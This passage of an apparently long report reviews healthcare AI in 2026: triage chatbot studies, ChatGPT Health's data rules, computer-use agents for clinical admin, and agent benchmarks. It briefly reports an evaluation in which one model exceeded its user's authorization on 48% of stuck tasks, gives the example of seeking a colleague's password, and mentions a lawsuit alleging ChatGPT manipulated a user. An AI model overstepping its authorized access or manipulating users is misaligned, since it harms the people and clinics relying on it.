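These chatbots had an easier task than one talking to a person in distress, because an AI model wrote the messages and included every relevant fact. The messages had a median length of 564 words. The reference answers were also uncertain, since two clinicians who rated the same case agreed only 63% of the time. Microsoft, which launched its own Copilot Health in March, employs two of the study's authors and paid for the clinicians' ratings.

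### A test with error limits set in advance

Unlike the researchers in these studies, a team at Verily, the company behind the Verily Me health assistant, set a pass mark for safety before testing a chatbot. The chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, asks patients about their symptoms and recommends a level of care. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team finalized the software and set the acceptable error rates before the test.

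The team created 772 usable cases. In each one, a simulated patient talked to the chatbot over several turns and revealed details only when asked. The chatbot also received an invented medical history with diagnoses, allergies and recent lab results. Five physicians reviewed each case without knowing the chatbot's advice, and the team treated their most common answer as correct.

| Error | Limit | Result | 95% confidence interval | Passed? |
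|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case sent to less urgent care | 5% | 28 of 406 (6.9%) | 4.6–9.8% | No |
| Non-urgent case told to manage at home | 15% | 56 of 305 (18.4%) | 14.2–23.2% | No |
| Less urgent case sent to more urgent care | 30% | 40 of 364 (11.0%) | 8.0–14.7% | Yes |

The chatbot could pass only if the whole confidence interval was below the limit. With 406 urgent cases, it could have missed only about 11, or 2.7%, and still passed the first test, but it missed 28.

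Verily could probably reduce those errors by making the chatbot more cautious, since it used little of its 30% allowance for overtriage. Some of the remaining errors may be matters of opinion. The chatbot missed 3 of the 312 cases (1%) that every physician on the panel considered urgent, and 25 of the other 94 (27%), on which the physicians disagreed.

The company is more believable for having published its own product's failure. But the test used simulated patients, who did better than real people in the UK experiment. Patwardhan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot needs a trial with real users before wider release.

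Research on older, simpler triage tools does include real patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found undertriage rates from 2% to 17% and overtriage rates from 8% to 29%. The 2% figure came from a study that counted only errors that could cause harm. No study in the review reported a serious injury or death caused by AI triage, but such events would be rare, and small studies could easily miss them.

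### What connected records might add

ChatGPT Health and Claude's personal connections are both based on the idea that a chatbot gives better advice when it can see a patient's records. The triage studies barely tested this. Ramaswamy and colleagues included lab results in some of their messages, which raised accuracy on the clear cases from 54.6% to 77.9%, mainly by reducing unnecessary appointments. In emergencies, undertriage was higher with the extra findings (56% against 47%), perhaps because normal results made some cases look less serious, although the difference could be chance.

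Verily's chatbot had a medical history for every patient, but the researchers did not run the same cases without one, so the results cannot show whether the history helped. The histories were also complete and tidy, unlike records that come from several clinics with gaps and duplicates.

None of these studies tested Claude with connected records. Weilnhammer et al. and Fraile Navarro et al. sent Claude models a single message that already contained the facts, so neither tested whether Claude would request the right records.

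## General release and administrative agents, March to December 2026

ChatGPT Health still had a waitlist when Microsoft announced Copilot Health on 12 March. Amazon had given patients of its One Medical clinics a health assistant in January. Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s growing healthcare footprint* lists both companies among those competing with OpenAI for a position in health care. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for individual clinicians before it opened ChatGPT Health to US adults generally.

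### A free ChatGPT for clinicians

Doctors could use ChatGPT for Healthcare, the January product, only if their hospital bought it. ChatGPT for Clinicians is free for eligible clinicians in the US, according to Pennic's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT for Healthcare* (2026). ChatGPT for Clinicians gave doctors whose employers had been slow to adopt AI a tool designed for their work.

Before the launch, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations during their routine clinical work. Becker's reports that they rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. If each conversation produced one rated response, about 28 were not rated safe and accurate. The doctors would have caught obvious mistakes, but a doctor looking up an unfamiliar drug may not recognize a wrong answer.

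The same product scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional. This score isn't directly comparable with the 99.6%, because the benchmark uses mostly difficult tasks and an accurate reply can score badly for what it omits.

Most of the clinician product's lead over rival models also came from the software around the model, which added 11 points to GPT-5.4's score. Without that software, GPT-5.4 was about one point ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 and four ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 43.8. A rival that built similar software might close much of the gap.

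### Why OpenAI dropped the separate space

On 23 July OpenAI began opening Health to all US adults with a ChatGPT account, including those on the Free plan. It was available on the web and on iPhones. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT health questions, up from the roughly 200 million implied by its January figures. The company again did not explain how it counted them.

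The biggest change was that ChatGPT can now use linked information in any conversation if the user agrees. In January, it could draw on linked records only inside the Health area. OpenAI then found that, among people with access, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside that area, and concluded that moving to it was an unnecessary step.

The 70% figure does not show why people stayed outside. OpenAI did not publish its definition of a health conversation, and its example was someone planning meals who wants ChatGPT to account for a food allergy. Few people would open a special area for that, though they might for a worrying kidney test. Others may have stayed outside to keep their records out of the conversation.

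The redesign fixes a problem with the January version, in which a user who had told Health about her statin could ask ordinary ChatGPT about grapefruit juice and get an answer that didn't account for the drug. ChatGPT can now ask to check her medication list while she is planning breakfast, though it still has to recognize that the question is medical. If she suspects it hasn't, she can type "@Health" in her message to bring in her health information.

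Her medication list may also be wrong. OpenAI warns that a drug can stay on the list after a patient stops taking it. Users can add details such as family history and remove old conditions and medicines, but they can only correct errors they notice, and someone who finds her records confusing is the least likely to notice them.

Health stayed in the ChatGPT menu, where users could manage their accounts and look at trends and past conversations. They could link Apple Health, records from US hospital systems, Function's blood tests and One Medical. Amazon owns One Medical, so a One Medical patient could discuss the same records with Amazon's assistant or ChatGPT.

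The models had changed too. Free plan users got GPT-5.5 Instant, and subscribers got GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI called its strongest model for health. The Mount Sinai researchers had tested neither. OpenAI said physicians had tested Health extensively with linked data before the release, but its announcement gave no error rates from those tests.

### Permission prompts and the new data rules

By default, ChatGPT asks before it uses linked medical records or Apple Health data to personalize an answer. The user can allow this once or always, and can reverse "always" in settings. People who see the prompt often may choose "always" to get rid of it, and ChatGPT could then draw on their medical history without asking, even in a conversation about restaurants.

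| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use linked records | Only in the Health area | In any conversation, with permission |
| Training of OpenAI's models | OpenAI excluded Health conversations | OpenAI excludes linked records, Apple Health data and any conversation that uses them |
| Memories | Memories from Health stayed in Health | Health conversations can create memories that personalize later chats |
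| After the user disconnects a source | b.well deleted its copies; chats remained | OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days; chats remain |
| Sharing with other apps | Off by default inside Health | Extra checks that the sharing matches the request, sometimes with a confirmation |

In July, OpenAI clarified that the exclusion from training applies regardless of a user's ChatGPT training setting. In one place on its January help page, it had promised the exclusion only "by default". OpenAI also does not use the linked data, or conversations that draw on it, to target advertising.

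But the protection against training now depends on where the information came from instead of where the conversation took place. In January, a woman who had linked no data could type in Health that her LDL cholesterol was 163, and OpenAI would not train on the conversation. Under the July rules, her ordinary ChatGPT setting applies, so OpenAI may train on the conversation unless she has opted out.

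ChatGPT does not create memories directly from medical records, but it can create them from conversations about those records. If she asks why her LDL is rising, ChatGPT might save a memory that she has high cholesterol. The permission prompts cover the linked data, but OpenAI does not say that they cover memories from earlier conversations. She can avoid creating memories by turning memory off or using a temporary chat.

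OpenAI also added checks for when ChatGPT passes health information to another service. In OpenAI's example, a user asks ChatGPT to send a running partner a training plan based on Apple Health data. The software checks that the plan contains what the user meant to share, and may ask for confirmation before sending it. OpenAI says it tests these checks by trying to defeat them.

HIPAA still did not cover the copies of records that patients linked. In January users had only one rule to remember, that health information stayed in Health, but they now have to keep track of their permission setting, training setting and memories.

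### A patient's lawsuit

Two days after the July release, CBS News published *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) with a video report about a man who is suing OpenAI under California law over ChatGPT's advice on mental health treatment. He also accuses the chatbot of manipulating him. One man's allegations are little evidence of how often ChatGPT gives harmful advice.

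The case could still affect Health. OpenAI says the product supports medical professionals and does not replace them. If a court ruled that ChatGPT was practising medicine without a licence when it gave personal advice, that description might do little to protect the company, especially if ChatGPT had read the patient's records.

### Claude takes over the mouse, August

Anthropic's main later step into hospital software was a general-purpose tool. On 20 August it made a new version of its computer-use tool generally available to developers. Computer-use agents are models that operate software by reading the screen, clicking and typing. This is the only way they can use many record systems, which have no interface for outside software.

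*Claude computer use in healthcare* (Locatelli, 2026) describes how Asteroid, a company that sells such agents, used the tool before its release. An older agent takes a screenshot, decides on one action, performs it and takes another screenshot. The new tool lets Claude plan several actions from one screenshot. In Asteroid's example, entering a patient's ID and a $120 payment took four screenshots and nine seconds with the old method, and one screenshot and four seconds with the new one.

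Asteroid tried the new method on four kinds of healthcare work:

| Task | Completed, before and after | Change in cost per task | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting reports from an EHR | 90% → 100% | −31% | −20% |
| Entering insurance claims | 77% → 100% | −32% | −59% |
| Creating tasks in an EHR | 100% → 100% | −29% | −7% |
| Collecting patient payments | 100% → 100% | −25% | −31% |

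Locatelli does not give the number of runs behind these percentages, and Asteroid has an interest in good results. The company's account of one error, in filling in date fields on forms, is more informative. A field may already contain a date, which the agent has to clear before typing a new one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 garbled the entry in more than 80% of runs, even when Asteroid warned them about the problem in their instructions. Opus 4.8 garbled it in 0.7% of runs.

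One customer's agents needed a human to step in during 8.9% of runs in April and about 1% in July. Asteroid also improved its own software in those months, so Claude does not account for the whole decrease.

Even so, Asteroid avoids having Claude read diagnosis codes from the screen when it can, because a model can mistake the zero in R06.02, the code for shortness of breath, for the letter O. Instead, the agent exports the patient's report as a file, and an ordinary program copies the code from it exactly. The same precaution would suit prior authorization, where one wrong character in a code could lead to a denial.

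The agents also handle far more records than a clerk could. One of Asteroid's workflows takes about eight minutes to extract clinical and demographic data on more than 85,000 patients. A fault in the workflow's instructions could affect thousands of records before anyone checked any of them. Asteroid's customers usually have no test copy of their systems, so the company built imitations where it can test changes without touching real patients' data.

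### Patient records and a new model, September

ChatGPT for Healthcare had launched without a clear way to access patients' charts. On 3 September, OpenAI announced tools that let healthcare organisations connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records, according to Broderick's *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records* (2026). Staff at a clinic with this connection could prepare the request for the patient with back pain without copying her notes into the chatbot by hand.

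They would still have to send the information to her insurer, often by filling in a form on its website. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released the same month, was much better suited to this. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer tasks, it scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

OpenAI also tested whether a model stuck on a difficult or impossible task would exceed what its user had authorized. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the released product, did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did. This matters to clinics because an agent whose login is rejected by an insurer's website should stop and report the problem, not look for a colleague's password.

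### The agents of 16 November

On 16 November, OpenAI released computer-use agents for health care that ran on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna. Clinics could use them through ChatGPT for Healthcare, individual clinicians through ChatGPT for Clinicians, and developers through the API. Google released its own agents for hospitals the same month and MedGemma 2 in December.

The main example in OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) starts with a message from a patient with back pain and ends with a request for an MRI scan. An agent would open her chart and look for how long the pain had lasted and which treatments had failed. It would then enter its findings on the insurer's website. A clinic can decide which systems the agent may use and which steps need a person's approval, and it can keep a log of what the agent did.

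The agent can make ordinary mistakes at each of these steps. It might open the chart of another patient with the same name, or list physiotherapy as a treatment the patient had tried when her doctor had only suggested it. A staff member approving the request would probably miss the second mistake unless they checked the form against the chart, because the form would look complete.

Agents that click through websites may also be a temporary solution. Once payers have the FHIR links that CMS requires, software could send requests directly, which is faster and carries less risk of misreading. But few providers in CAQH's survey had started work on their side of the connection, so the agents could be useful for years. Locatelli expects much the same for health software in general.

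OpenAI named four partners: Abridge, Ambience, the insurer Cigna Healthcare, and CVS Health, which owns pharmacies and an insurer. They were applying the agents to authorization requests, referrals, discharge planning and contact with patients between visits. This was testing, according to the headline of Landi's *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (2026), so the partnerships don't show that the agents were already in routine use.

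OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* also reports improved clinical answers. The release included more than 20 plugins, which connect ChatGPT to other companies' products. Some come from companies, such as Availity and Stedi, that carry claims and other transactions between providers and payers. Another is UpToDate Expert AI, from Wolters Kluwer, whose chief medical officer had questioned OpenAI's physician testing in January.

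### What the 99% safety figure measures

OpenAI tested the agents on the messages and notes in a doctor's EHR inbox, using simulated tasks that physicians designed. In one, Pennic reports, the agent had to read the notes on a child's fracture and a log of the child's weight, then draft instructions for the child's carer on ibuprofen and cast care, and write a separate note for the chart. It left the message unsent and the note unsigned for a clinician to check.

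Reviewers rated 99% of GPT-6 Astra's work on 325 tasks clinically safe. Physicians rated the work "very helpful" or "extremely helpful" in 93% of 646 assessments, about two per task. Pennic describes the reviewers as independent.

If the remaining 1% means three unsafe tasks, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 2.7%. At those rates, a clinic that gave the agent 1,000 messages a month would get 2 to 27 unsafe drafts. But Pennic describes the 99% both as a rating across tasks and as the share of the model's actions that were safe. A task takes many actions, so if the second description is right, more than 1% of tasks could include an unsafe action.

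The ibuprofen task also shows how much would depend on the clinician who signs. At 10 milligrams per kilogram, a 20-kilogram child needs 200 milligrams. If the agent used an old entry of 15 kilograms from the log, it would write 150 milligrams. The message would still read well, and the clinician would find the mistake only by checking the log.

OpenAI ran the models at their maximum reasoning effort, which generally makes a model slower and more expensive. A hospital that chose a lower setting to save money might get worse results. The company also evaluated administrative work and cost, but the 99% and 93% figures come from the inbox tasks and don't measure how often an agent will complete a clinic's MRI request.

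### Independent tests of office work

Researchers outside the three companies had tested computer-use agents on healthcare software earlier in the year, and the agents often failed to finish.

*HealthAdminBench*, by Bedi, Welch and colleagues, comes closest to the work that OpenAI and Anthropic were selling. The team, from Stanford and the company Kinetic Systems, wrote 135 tasks covering prior authorization, appeals against denials, and orders for medical equipment. The agents worked in an imitation EHR, two imitation insurers' websites and a fax system, since many US clinics still use fax.

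The tasks break down into 1,698 steps that a grader can check, or almost 13 per task. If errors were independent, an agent that got each step right 95% of the time would complete all 13 only about half the time.

The scores were far lower than that when every model had the same basic set-up, which gave it only screenshots and some guidance on the websites. According to Steel.dev, which publishes a leaderboard for the test, Qwen 3.5 from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 13.3% (18 of the 135 tasks), Gemini 3.1 Pro 11.9% (16 tasks) and GPT-5.4 5.9% (8 tasks).

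GPT-5.4 scored far higher when it ran in OpenAI's own computer-use software. According to the leaderboard's notes, differences in set-up change the scores more than the choice of model does. A hospital that compared the models by these scores alone could easily pick the wrong one.

CHI-Bench, another test of healthcare agents, appeared in May, and its best agent resolved 28% of the tasks.

*MedCUA-Bench* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested clinical work, such as recording a triage assessment, entering orders and viewing scans. Researchers from Microsoft Research Asia and Fudan University wrote its 216 tasks with help from two practising physicians. Fifteen of the 18 settings imitated hospital software and were built from product manuals. One was OpenEMR, a real EHR that anyone can install, and two used a real program for viewing medical images.

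Each agent attempted every task twice, making 432 attempts. One version of the instructions stated only the goal, as a senior doctor might when delegating, and the other listed the fields and buttons in order. An agent that succeeds only with the step-by-step version has trouble working out the procedure. If it fails with both, it may be unable to operate the screen.

A program checked the result for safety as well as completion. It looked for five kinds of problem, including work on the wrong patient, incorrect data and skipped steps such as a required second signature. The score for one attempt is:

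**Score = 1 if the agent completed the task, otherwise 0, minus a penalty for each safety violation**

A critical violation, which could directly harm a patient, carries a penalty of 1. The penalty is 0.3 for a major violation and 0.05 for a minor one. The score cannot go below −1. An agent that completes an order but commits one major violation scores 0.7. The success rates in the table are stricter and count only attempts with no penalty.

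| Model | Success, all tasks | Success on OpenEMR | Ran out of steps, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 8.3% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52.6% | 8.3% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 8.3% | 53.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 30.8% | 0% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 14.6% | 4.2% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6% | 0% | 95.1% |

The researchers tested 23 agents in all. The best open-source one, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B, managed 16.2%, and most of the others were below 5%.

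The drop on OpenEMR is the most worrying result for a hospital because OpenEMR is the only real EHR in the test. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to OpenEMR's nested menus, pop-up windows and crowded forms with small buttons. The percentages are consistent with only 24 attempts per model, with the three best agents each completing two. One more success would have raised an agent's score to 12.5%.

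The step limit matters even more. The researchers stopped each attempt after 30 steps, and GPT-5.4 hit that limit in 43.3% of its attempts. About 2.5% failed in another way, such as a critical violation, so nearly all of GPT-5.4's failures were unfinished tasks. A clinic is more likely to notice an incomplete form than a completed one with the wrong patient's name on it.

An agent can easily use up 30 steps in real software. In one record system that Locatelli describes, an agent needed about 46 rounds with the model for a single part of a job, mostly to scroll through a long list to find a clinician. Asteroid then told it to type the name, which halved the number of rounds and cut the cost of that part from 83 cents to 34. With the same help and a higher step limit, the agents in Yu and colleagues' test might have completed many more tasks.

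Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are another reason not to rank the models by these tests. It scored twice as high as GPT-5.4 in the basic version of HealthAdminBench but less than a tenth as high in MedCUA-Bench. The tasks differed, and so did the software through which each model saw and controlled the screen. The difference in software probably contributed to such a large change in ranking.

OpenAI's 99% and these much lower scores also measure different things. OpenAI's reviewers judged whether the work was safe, and an agent that stops halfway through a form may have done nothing unsafe. A hospital needs to know how often the agent finishes and how often it makes a mistake that staff would miss.

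The models in the table are also older. Yu and colleagues published in June, three months before the release of GPT-6 Astra, which is clearly better at general computer work. The date-field error nearly disappeared between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, another sign that such scores go out of date quickly. The 8.3% on OpenEMR therefore probably understates what the best agents could do by December.

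Anthropic ran HealthAdminBench on newer models for the report it published with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* page includes those results on its leaderboard but notes that the set-up was different. Anthropic used its own version of the test, gave the models written instructions for each website and allowed one attempt per task. Claude Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, graded the results. Anthropic says the scores are not directly comparable with the published ones. Written instructions are fair help, since a hospital could supply them too, but an outside grader would make the results easier to trust.
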